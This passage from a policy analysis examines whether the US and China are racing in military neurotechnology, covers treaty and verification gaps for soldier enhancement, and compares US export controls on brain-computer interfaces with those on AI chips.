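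Official statements offer more support for the idea of a race. John Ratcliffe, then US director of national intelligence, wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2020 that China had conducted tests on members of the PLA in the hope of developing soldiers with "biologically enhanced capabilities". He did not describe the tests, so outsiders could not assess the claim. French and British officials have made similar but vaguer remarks. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* presents neurotechnology both as a possible key to US defence and as a potential risk if adversaries develop it. But when DARPA launched N3, its main attempt at an interface for healthy troops, it cited the speed of future conflicts and did not name a rival. Talk of a rival also helps agencies win funding, so it is better evidence that states suspect each other than that they are responding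 to each other's programs.

The timing of the programs mostly has explanations other than an arms race. DARPA funded its first BCI research in 1974, long before China had a comparable program. In the 2000s it put a large effort into brain-controlled artificial limbs in response to injuries. Geoffrey Ling, an Army doctor who went on to lead much of that work, had treated Afghan children who had lost hands to mines. Roadside bombs in Iraq then made the problem urgent for the Pentagon. China formalised its brain project three years after the American one began. It may have been imitating the United States, but the American project was a civilian program.

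Russia is harder to judge. The newspaper Kommersant reported in 2021 that the government had approved a program on controlling electronic devices through brain implants. A Kremlin spokesman would neither confirm nor deny it. Even if the report was accurate, it does not show that the program had a military purpose or was a response to another country.

The introduction to a 2025 post on the ICRC's law blog describes BCIs as "being field-tested by countries such as the United States and China", while UNIDIR found that military work had hardly left the laboratory. Both can be true, because a field test is not deployment. The US Air Force's trial of EEG headphones, for example, is still a study. *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a 2019 US Army report, predicted that special forces, pilots and drone operators would be using neural implants by 2030. With little more than three years left, no US armed service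 has announced plans to implant healthy troops.

This evidence points to commercial competition and parallel research, with some mutual suspicion. A secret program could change that judgment, but it would be part of a race only if a rival was responding to it.

### Who will adopt brain interfaces first?

Kosal and Putney tried to predict whether the United States or China would be the first to adopt BCIs widely for commercial and military use. They gathered indicators that might affect adoption and sorted them by which country each one favoured. They then used reports of current BCI use to decide which group of indicators mattered more.

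| Indicator | United States | China | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation system | Stronger support for basic research | Mostly public funding; strong in manufacturing | United States |
| Planned budget of national brain project | $6 billion | About $1 billion | United States |
| Share of world BCI revenue, 2019 | About 40% for North America | No separate figure | United States |
| Government and goals | Brain project focused on science and medicine | Civilian and military goals aligned; state can order adoption | China |
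| Public attitudes | 69% worried by the idea of brain implants or similar devices | More acceptance of data collection by the state | China |
| Monkeys in research colonies | About 40,000 | Nearly 300,000 | China |

Chinese state-owned companies had reported using EEG headsets to monitor the attention of power-plant and railway workers, while the researchers found no similar reports from American companies. From this difference in current use, they concluded that China was more likely to be first in both the commercial and the military sector.

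The forecast has a weak basis. A comparison of two countries on six indicators cannot show which of the six drives adoption. The decisive reports came from civilian workplaces, where the headsets only read brain signals. Such devices can be developed without animal trials, so China's advantage in monkeys was irrelevant to them. The evidence on culture relied partly on national scores first built from surveys of IBM employees, and on studies of other technologies such as mobile phones. Kosal and Putney acknowledged that better information about China might change their conclusion.

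Events since then have partly supported the commercial half of the forecast. China has approved implants for sale, but only for patients. Neither country's armed forces have adopted BCIs.

A prediction about who will be first can encourage a race, though it is not evidence that one is under way. In The Cipher Brief, a national security website, Putney argued that the United States must prepare for China to deploy such devices. Preparing could mean only learning how to detect or disrupt them. But if the United States prepared by building its own, and Chinese officers took that as a threat, the prediction would have helped start the competition.

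### Fear of a psychic gap

States can also respond to a capability that does not exist. Around 1960, French magazines reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy with the submarine Nautilus. The Navy denied it, but the Soviet physiologist Leonid Vasiliev used the story to argue for Soviet research and soon headed a telepathy laboratory at Leningrad University.

American officials then began to worry about the Soviet work. A 1972 report for the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that it might one day allow the Soviet Union to learn the contents of secret documents, influence American leaders or kill people from a distance. That year the CIA began paying the Stanford Research Institute in California to study "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe distant places by mental effort. The Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency later continued the work under several code names, the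 last of which was Stargate.

The US government funded remote viewing partly because it feared Soviet progress and partly because some officials and researchers sincerely believed that it worked. In 1988 the US National Research Council reviewed the field for the Army and found no scientific justification for believing in such abilities, but the program continued until 1995, when the CIA commissioned a final evaluation. Its two outside experts disagreed about whether the laboratory results showed a real statistical effect, but the evaluation found that remote viewing had never guided an intelligence operation. The government then closed the program, after spending about $20 million over more than two decades.

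The spending was understandable at first, because a small chance that the Soviet Union might gain a decisive advantage seemed to justify a small budget. It was a mistake to continue after independent reviewers had found nothing useful.

Unlike telepathy, brain interfaces have been shown to work in patients, so the precedent applies to particular claims about a rival rather than to the technology as a whole. One example is the allegation that China leads the world in weapons that control the brain. A government that hears such a claim can ask independent scientists whether the effect is possible before it pays for an equivalent.

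### The stronger case: human-machine teaming

US officials have publicly linked human-machine teaming to competition with China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said they would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. In its 2019 defence white paper, China warned of a growing technological gap that threatened its military security, and accused the United States of intensifying competition between major powers.

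Human-machine teaming also has a much larger budget than neurotechnology. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, 48 times DARPA's request for Warfighting Performance, which includes some of the agency's neurotechnology along with much else. Not all of the $13.4 billion is for teaming, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

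The timing is less clear. China showed an uncrewed jet flying beside a fighter within weeks of the second American design's first flight, but aircraft take years to develop, so the Chinese flight cannot have been a response to the American one. If the two countries were reacting to each other, it was probably to plans and prototypes from years earlier.

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest evidence of each side responding to the other's technology. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam the radio links of each other's drones. Russia responded by fielding drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and Ukraine followed. Both sides have also added software that keeps a drone on its target after the link fails. The cable preserves the operator's control until impact, while the software reduces it. These changes took months, and both sides have used them in combat.

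The Russian-Ukrainian competition therefore meets the definition. The American-Chinese one probably does too, although American responses are better documented than Chinese ones, partly because the United States publishes more.

The military AI race could eventually extend to neurotechnology. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe a possible "enhancement race", in which states drop legal and ethical safeguards to avoid falling behind. They think competition in military AI could make this more tempting if neurotechnology proved useful for directing machines. UNIDIR adds that enhancement could divide armed forces into "neuro-capable haves and have-nots". Both outcomes would require devices that work much better than today's.

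### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in Samarkand. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that governments can use as a basis for national policy. UNESCO had 194 member states at the time, including the United States, which had already announced that it would leave at the end of 2026.

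UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology ethics promotes the "peaceful use" of neurotechnology and prohibits any explicit or implicit coercion to use it, according to a brochure from UNESCO's British, Canadian and German national commissions. People should be able to opt in to using it at work and withdraw at any time, and employers should not collect neural data outside working hours. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, governments should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement, and should issue guidance on which kinds of enhancement are acceptable and which are off limits.

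If these rules applied to soldiers, an order to wear a brain-monitoring headset would conflict with the rule on coercion, and the US Air Force's plan to record troops off duty would conflict with the restriction to working hours. But the brochure covers medicine, consumer products, work and children, and has no section on armed forces. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists use in "military or security settings" only as one risk of misuse. UNIDIR concluded that international governance of neurotechnology had not yet considered its military application.

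A government could decide for itself that a barracks is a workplace, or argue that defending the country is a peaceful use. A non-binding text would not settle disagreements over these interpretations.

The recommendation could still influence later laws. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so laws that follow this precedent might not protect soldiers.

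### The biological and chemical weapons conventions

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bind the United States, China and Russia. Together they apply to any biological agent, toxin or toxic chemical unless it serves a permitted purpose, so they would cover a new drug that confused or sedated enemy soldiers even if it was unknown when states wrote the treaties.

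The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and this exemption has caused disputes. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of opioid drugs, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 the convention's members decided by vote that the exemption does not cover aerosols that act on the central nervous system.

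These treaties restrict attacks on other people's brains much more than changes to soldiers' own brains. A pilot who takes a stimulant tablet to stay awake is not using its toxicity against an enemy, so the tablet is not a chemical weapon. An EEG headset or an electrode contains no biological agent and does not rely on toxicity. A genetically modified virus that carried a new gene into soldiers' neurons would be a harder case, because lawyers could disagree about whether enhancing a soldier is a "peaceful" purpose.

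A microwave weapon of the kind alleged in the NeuroStrike reports would probably fall outside both conventions as well, because it would use radiation. Mantellassi and Madziwa say that states would first have to decide whether such a device was a weapon and then find the right forum. One precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before those weapons were widely used. The protocol belongs to the same convention under which the talks on autonomous weapons stalled in November, so a similar ban on devices that attack the brain would need consensus.

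### The US-China statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Six months before the Lima meeting, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China's agreement is therefore a rare example of rivals responding to each other with restraint.

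The commitment was relatively easy to make. Neither president had an obvious reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither country would gain much by developing such a system alone. In terms of the payoff tables, the two countries mainly needed confidence in each other, which a public statement can partly provide.

The statement covers little beyond the final decision to launch. It leaves out conventional weapons and the software that interprets warnings before a president decides. It is not a treaty, provides for no inspections and does not define human control. A leader who sent a launch order through a brain interface would presumably still comply, because a person would have made the decision. The statement is therefore more useful as evidence of what the two governments can agree on in human-machine teaming than as evidence about neurotechnology.

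### Proposals for more openness

UNIDIR suggests that states voluntarily report research on neurotechnology with potential military significance. It also calls for a review of how well existing disarmament agreements could deal with the technology, and for rules on military neurotechnology that build on the human rights guidelines now being developed at the UN.

Governments could reduce the risk of a race by reporting details such as whether a project used healthy volunteers, whether the device could stimulate the brain as well as read it, and how often it made mistakes. Readers of DARPA's public notices can already tell how far its optical systems are from a working headset. If the technology offers only a small advantage, a state that learns it has little to fear from its rival will find it easier to hold back.

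Voluntary reporting has a poor record, however. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in the 1980s to exchange information every year on research centres and defence programs, but only about half do so in a typical year. The projects that cause the most concern are also the easiest to leave out, and a state may withhold information to hide that it is behind or to avoid helping others catch up.

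### Why a ban on enhancement would be hard to verify

Inspections could make restraint possible even when developing alone would bring a large advantage. Suppose inspectors discover a secret program with probability q. The other state then develops too, which leaves the cheat with 1 instead of 4. Against a state that holds back, cheating is now worth:

4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

Holding back is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once q is greater than one third. If inspectors found two out of three programs, cheating would be worth only 2, the same as in the small-advantage table.

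For cognitive enhancement, the chance of discovery would probably be low. Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but the evidence of enhancement is a tablet, a headset or a small object under the skin:

| Method | What inspectors could look for | Why it would prove little |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drug | Traces in blood or urine | The traces disappear within days, and a doctor may have prescribed the drug |
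| Stimulation headset | The device | The user can take it off, and similar devices treat patients |
| Monitoring headset | The device and its data | It may be safety equipment or an ordinary consumer product |
| Implant | A scar or an object on a scan | It may be a treatment, and a scan does not reveal what its software does |

Any device that runs on software could be reprogrammed after an inspection. An implant that treats depression on the day of the inspection might run a different program a week later. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but the owner would probably regard both the code and the soldier's brain data as secret.

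To prove enhancement, inspectors would also have to know what a soldier could do without enhancement. No armed force would readily let foreign inspectors test its pilots' performance. States would first have to agree on what counts as augmentation, and even close allies define it differently.

False accusations would be common, because any large army has veterans with medical devices and each unexplained implant could prompt an accusation. Several false accusations might destroy the trust the agreement was supposed to create.

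Doping in sport gives some idea of how hard a ban would be to verify. Athletes agree to give samples, and testers know who they are. Yet an anonymous survey at the 2011 world athletics championships suggested that more than 40 per cent of competitors had used banned substances or methods in the previous year, while only about 0.5 per cent of the tests were positive. Cheating by soldiers would be harder to detect because their own governments would help them hide the evidence.

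States have also hidden much larger programs. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the biggest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The convention has never had inspectors.

A narrower ban on implants for healthy soldiers would be easier to verify. Implantation requires surgeons, hospitals and years of follow-up care, so a program for hundreds of troops would leave records and many potential witnesses, including civilian doctors who would treat some of the soldiers after they left the service.

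## How do export controls on neurotechnology compare with those on AI chips?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has considered similar controls on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) since 2018 but, as far as is publicly known, has never issued a rule specifically for them. Instead it relies mainly on a blacklist of Chinese military institutes, and in 2026 it fined an American company for supplying one of them. Chips are much easier to control because officials can measure their performance and only a few companies can make the best ones. Even so, the chip controls have not kept Chinese AI models far behind American ones.

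### Eight years of questions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorised the Commerce Department to control "emerging" technologies essential to national security. That November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of dual-use goods, named 14 broad categories for review, including AI, robotics, hypersonics and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). BIS asked the public which technologies within each category were worth controlling, but the list itself imposed no restrictions.

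The legal test in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. If a technology qualifies, exporters need a licence at least for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

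About 13 replies to the 2018 notice dealt with BCIs. One commenter pointed out that other countries already had the technology. Another warned that strict American controls could drive research abroad, and cited commercial satellites and lidar, a laser-based sensor, as earlier cases where controls did harm. Others wanted allies to adopt the same controls. The main forum for coordinating them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so new controls are hard to agree on.

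BIS asked for comments again in October 2021, but only about BCIs. It asked whether the United States was ahead, whether foreign companies already sold such devices, and whether controls on software would do more damage than controls on hardware. Most commenters called BCIs a medical technology and opposed controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS had received few comments and wanted more information, so it held a public conference in February 2023.

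No BCI rule had followed by August 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described specific controls that month as "proposed, but not yet finalized". This overstates the progress, because the 2018 and 2021 notices contained questions but no draft controls. In June, BIS sent a broader rule on "Critical Technologies Controls" to the White House for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) found the published description too vague to show what the rule would cover.

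Part of the difficulty is that BIS cannot simply control "brain-computer interfaces". According to the slides from BIS's *Brain Computer Interface Export Controls Conference* (2023), each control must name specific hardware, software or technical information, with specific parameters. Earlier controls under the 2018 law cover items such as certain microwave transistors and underwater transducers. BIS has not published a comparable description of a militarily important BCI.

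### Officials, companies and patients

Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told the conference that some people were "thinking superman in combat". He feared what an autocratic government might do with the technology and said some regulation might be necessary, though he did not know what form it would take. Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* reports that his colleague Matt Borman expected any control to cover only a "slice" of the field. Borman's model was a 2020 rule that covered software for analysing geospatial images but did not cover other AI.

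Company executives were most worried about losing staff. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so a company might need a licence before a Chinese engineer could join a project. Marcus Gerhardt, who ran the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, said its work had "relied heavily on Chinese citizens". Matt Angle of Paradromics said that people born abroad had built the industry. Their concern was reasonable, though both had a commercial interest in avoiding regulation.

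Patients' advocates feared delays to treatment. Jen French, who has paralysis in all four limbs and uses an implanted prosthesis, urged officials to ignore the "hype" about human augmentation. Blair Casey of Team Gleason, a charity for people with ALS, showed slides that put average survival after diagnosis at two to five years. A year's delay could therefore mean that some patients never get to use a device.

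The patients had the stronger case on the available evidence. Healthy people still control machines better with their hands, so Estevez could not point to a BCI that would make an enemy soldier more dangerous. But waiting for such a device is also risky, because export controls work best before a technology spreads. For implants, that time has probably passed, since Chinese surgeons are already implanting a Chinese device that China's regulator has approved.

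### A military academy on the blacklist

BIS can also control exports by customer. In December 2021 it placed the Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS), a research body of the Chinese military, and 11 of its institutes on the Entity List. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) accuses them of using biotechnology for Chinese military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry".

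BIS did not elaborate on the weaponry, according to Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities*. But a senior US official named brain-machine interfaces, gene editing and human performance enhancement among the military applications that China was trying to develop, according to CCAS, an Indian organisation that summarised the press reports. A listing requires "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation threatens US interests, a much lower standard than proof that a weapon exists.

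Exporters need a licence to send the academy anything covered by US export rules, and BIS refuses these licences by default. Officials therefore do not have to decide whether a device is a BCI or whether it is powerful enough to restrict.

Less than two months after the listing, the academy began to receive American equipment for recording brain signals. Plexon, a small company in Dallas, exported eight systems between February 2022 and August 2023, according to MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026). The systems use electrodes in animals' brains to pick out the signals of individual neurons. Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine* explains that the orders came through Plexon's distributor in Asia and that Plexon may not have known who the customer was, but US law punishes such exports regardless of intent.

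Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty in August 2026. BIS suspended the penalty for five years and will waive it if the company completes an audit and commits no further violations. The government could therefore punish Plexon without a BCI rule, but by then the academy already had the equipment.

BIS called the Plexon system a "brain-machine interface" and cited its own unfinished proposals. Export Law Blog objects that the system only records, whereas BIS's 2021 notice described a BCI as carrying information both to and from the brain. That definition would also exclude the NEO implant, which detects an intention to grasp but sends nothing back into the brain, so a usable rule would need a better one.

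### Investment, Europe and China

In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring Americans from most new private investments in Chinese BCI companies. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) reports that the ban would cover implants, EEG headsets and their software, with no technical threshold and no exception for medical uses. Comments are due by 7 December. If the rule is adopted, an American fund could no longer back a Chinese headset start-up, but an American company could still sell it electrodes, because supply contracts are not investments.

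Treasury's rule covers all BCIs, so Treasury doesn't have to define which ones are dangerous. This makes the rule easy to apply but hard to justify on military grounds, since it applies equally to a sleep headband and a military prototype. It also cuts off only American money, and Chinese BCI companies have other investors and state subsidies.

European governments can restrict exports of some neurotechnology even if it isn't on a control list. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation mainly covers listed goods, but it also requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. The EU declared an arms embargo on China in 1989, though member states interpret it differently. The regulation defines military use narrowly, mainly as building goods into weapons or using them to develop or produce weapons, so an EEG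 system for studying fatigue in pilots might not qualify.

China has its own list of controlled dual-use goods, and in December 2024 it banned their export to US military users. Its 2021 privacy law restricts sending health data and other sensitive personal information abroad, and would probably cover recordings from a patient's implant. China has no privacy or security rules specific to neural data, according to an analysis by the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, summarised by Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *Future of Health Care*.

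### How to score a chip

The first US chip controls, in October 2022, combined a limit on computing power with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that kept the computing power but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed and adopted a score called total processing performance. The calculation is:

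1. Find how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second at a given precision. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations.
2. Multiply by the precision, which is the number of bits in each number.
3. Repeat for every precision the chip supports and take the highest result.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 2,370. That is below the main threshold and just under a second threshold of 2,400, which BIS had set for less powerful chips.

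BIS also divides the score by the chip's area. Without this second measure, a company could sell many small chips that each stayed under the limit and let the buyer combine them.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to sell China chips that have a performance score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. These chips still need a license, and BIS presumes it will refuse applications for chips that don't meet both limits.

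| Chip | Score | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Review for sales to China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

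The H20 shows why limiting computing power alone was not enough. It has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but faster memory, which matters a great deal when a trained AI model is answering users. Each time BIS set a limit, Nvidia designed a chip that stayed within it, and officials then had to decide whether to change the limit.

### From ban to licence

US policy on AI chip exports changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May, before it was enforced. It had stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April but reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger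 H200 in return for a 25 per cent cut for the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The January 2026 rule put that decision into effect with several conditions. An American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The number of a given chip sold to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and exports to China may not delay American orders. The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

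Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say he later pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

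By then China's government had become the main obstacle. It was issuing import licences case by case, and most of the chips that each company had US permission to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

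AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because the $2.4 billion spread across all of those chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold.

The United States has meanwhile tightened the rules outside China. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Wise, a trade lawyer. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will rent such companies a "significant volume" of computing power. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences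 for exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on, but exempts American companies that report their shipments.

### Do the chip controls work?

Smuggling has weakened export controls on AI chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case in which one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The case proves that smuggling took place on a large scale, but prosecutions cannot show how much went undetected.

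Chinese AI models are also close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) used benchmark scores to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on sale. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind, even though Amazon can buy all the chips it wants. A chip shortage therefore cannot be the main reason why open-weight models trail closed ones.

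The three-month gap is good evidence that the controls have not stopped China from building strong models. It does not show that they had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips abroad until November, so the comparison does not test a strict ban. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap is probably wider.

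Better algorithms help explain the result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

That is within reach of a company with a modest number of licensed chips. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, according to the Reuters report. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, the calculation would be:

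1. Each chip performs 0.4 × 989 trillion, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, operations a second.
2. Ten thousand chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁸.
3. Dividing 10²⁶ by that number gives about 25 million seconds, or roughly 290 days.

A large training run would take about a month with 100,000 chips. A Chinese company would need more operations if its algorithms were less efficient than Anthropic's. But an export control that leaves a company with 10,000 chips slows such a run without preventing it.

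Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and companies need chips to serve their customers. The controls may therefore limit how many ideas Chinese laboratories can test, and how many people can use their models, more than they limit the quality of the best model. For an armed force, the number of systems it can run at once could matter as much as a small difference in quality.

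The controls have also had a drawback, because they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, although China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. James describes Chinese-made chips as cornering the home market by August 2026, and Beijing limits H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. A future American ban will achieve less as China's chip industry succeeds.

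### Where the two technologies differ

| Question | AI chips | BCIs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a measurable threshold? | Yes, though BIS has had to revise it | No agreed measure |
| How concentrated is supply? | A few designers and one main manufacturer | Many companies and laboratories in several countries |
| What can China make? | Usable chips, but not the best | Approved implants, EEG headsets and its own decoders |
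| What would controls cost patients? | Little directly | Delays to devices for paralysis and loss of speech |
| How easy is detection? | Single chips are easy to hide, large data centres are not | Headsets, implants and software are all easy to hide |

Supply is perhaps the biggest difference. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. American rules can cover chips made abroad because their production depends on American technology. No company has a comparable position in BCIs. Gel electrodes and EEG amplifiers are ordinary laboratory goods, and Neurable sells its EEG headphones to consumers.

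China's capacity also makes a ban on BCI exports less useful. NSCEB (2026) calls China's "emerging global leadership" in BCIs a strategic risk. If that judgment is right, the United States has less to withhold. Bettelheim and Owens report that the commission's proposed remedies include a clearer approval path for American implants and a way for public insurance to pay for them. Both would help American companies compete with or without an export ban.

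Detection is difficult in both fields, but large numbers of AI chips are easier to detect than neurotechnology. Ten thousand H200s draw about seven megawatts before cooling, so a large data centre needs a power supply that outsiders can often see. A military laboratory could test a headset in an ordinary room. The decoder is software that can be emailed, and US export rules do not cover published research.

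### Could channels or resolution serve as a threshold?

An export limit based on the number of channels a device can record would be simple to write, but it would fall mainly on patients. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and China's Beinao-1 has 128, and both are for people with severe disabilities. A threshold of 1,000 would cover Neuralink's implant but none of the EEG caps that military laboratories have used to steer robots.

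More channels do not reliably mean better control, either. One rough equivalent of the chip score would be the amount of raw data a device produces, which is the number of channels, multiplied by the measurements each takes per second and the bits in each measurement:

- An implant with 1,024 channels, 20,000 measurements a second and 10 bits in each produces about 205 million bits a second.
- An EEG cap with 64 channels, 1,000 measurements a second and 24 bits in each produces about 1.5 million.

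The implant scores about 130 times as high, but the best reported Neuralink user sends only about ten times as much information as the soldier who directed a robot dog by EEG. Some electrodes record nothing useful, and performance depends heavily on the decoder and the user. BIS's 2021 notice cites an estimate that 15 to 30 per cent of people cannot produce signals strong enough to operate a BCI at all. A better decoder could also raise performance after the device was exported, without changing its score.

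Foreign supply would further weaken an export limit based on channel count. The Belgian research centre imec makes Neuropixels, probes with 384 recording channels that laboratories around the world use in animals. If the United States set a limit below 384 channels, Chinese buyers would turn to imec unless European governments adopted the same limit.

Resolution is a more promising criterion if a rule combines it with speed and applies only to devices that need no surgery. With DARPA's target for N3 as a starting point, a rule could cover any non-invasive device that records from a cubic millimetre of brain or less within 50 milliseconds. This would exclude scalp EEG, which is too coarse, and brain scanners that track blood flow, which are too slow. Implants would also be exempt. The rule would apply to the type of device that healthy soldiers might wear.

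Mike Wolmetz of Johns Hopkins APL gave some support for this focus at the 2023 conference. He argued in his slides that surgical implants were unlikely to reach large numbers of people, while non-surgical devices with similar resolution might offer "strategic advantages" for national security. His laboratory develops such non-surgical devices, so he had a reason to emphasise them, but the risks of surgery still support his point about implants.

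Measuring a headset's resolution would be harder than scoring a chip, because skull thickness, hair and movement all affect the result, whereas a chip performs the same calculation in every laboratory. Officials would need a standard artificial head that produces known signals, and companies could still dispute how well it represented a real one. A successful device would also have great medical value, because it could help patients who do not want an operation. BIS could start by requiring licences for military customers but not for hospitals.

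### Narrower controls

Controls on end users are currently the most practical option. They apply to any equipment, leave civilian hospitals unaffected and do not depend on a definition of a brain-computer interface. The National University of Defense Technology, whose researchers have steered a robot and a vehicle by EEG, has been on the Entity List since 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. But a listed laboratory can still buy through a distributor, as the Academy of Military Medical Sciences did, or through a partner that is not on the list.

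BIS tried to close part of that gap in 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A simpler step would be to require exporters of neural recording equipment to get the final customer's name from every distributor. Plexon's case suggests that this could matter more than a new technical threshold.

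Drones offer a precedent for treating civilian and military buyers differently. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS raised the flight time at which national security controls apply to certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours, but kept its restrictions on military users. A similar rule for BCIs could let a company sell a headset without a licence to a Chinese hospital but not to an air force laboratory. The rule would work less well in China than elsewhere, because military-civil fusion encourages hospitals and universities to share what they learn with the military.

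Controls on components have a better record in chips. In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need and few companies make (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*). An equivalent part is hard to find in a BCI. DARPA's optical system uses 1,310-nanometre light, which is also standard in telecommunications, so banning suitable lasers would affect a large civilian industry. Specialised electrodes or custom chips for processing neural signals might be better candidates for controls if only a few companies could make them.

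Military contracts give the US government another way to protect its most sensitive work. The US Munitions List already covers some developmental electronics funded by the Defense Department, unless the contract identifies them as having both civil and military uses. DARPA could strictly control a headset designed only for soldiers while letting a medical version be exported freely. The contract could also specify which results researchers may publish. Such terms would not affect research in China or companies that take no military money.

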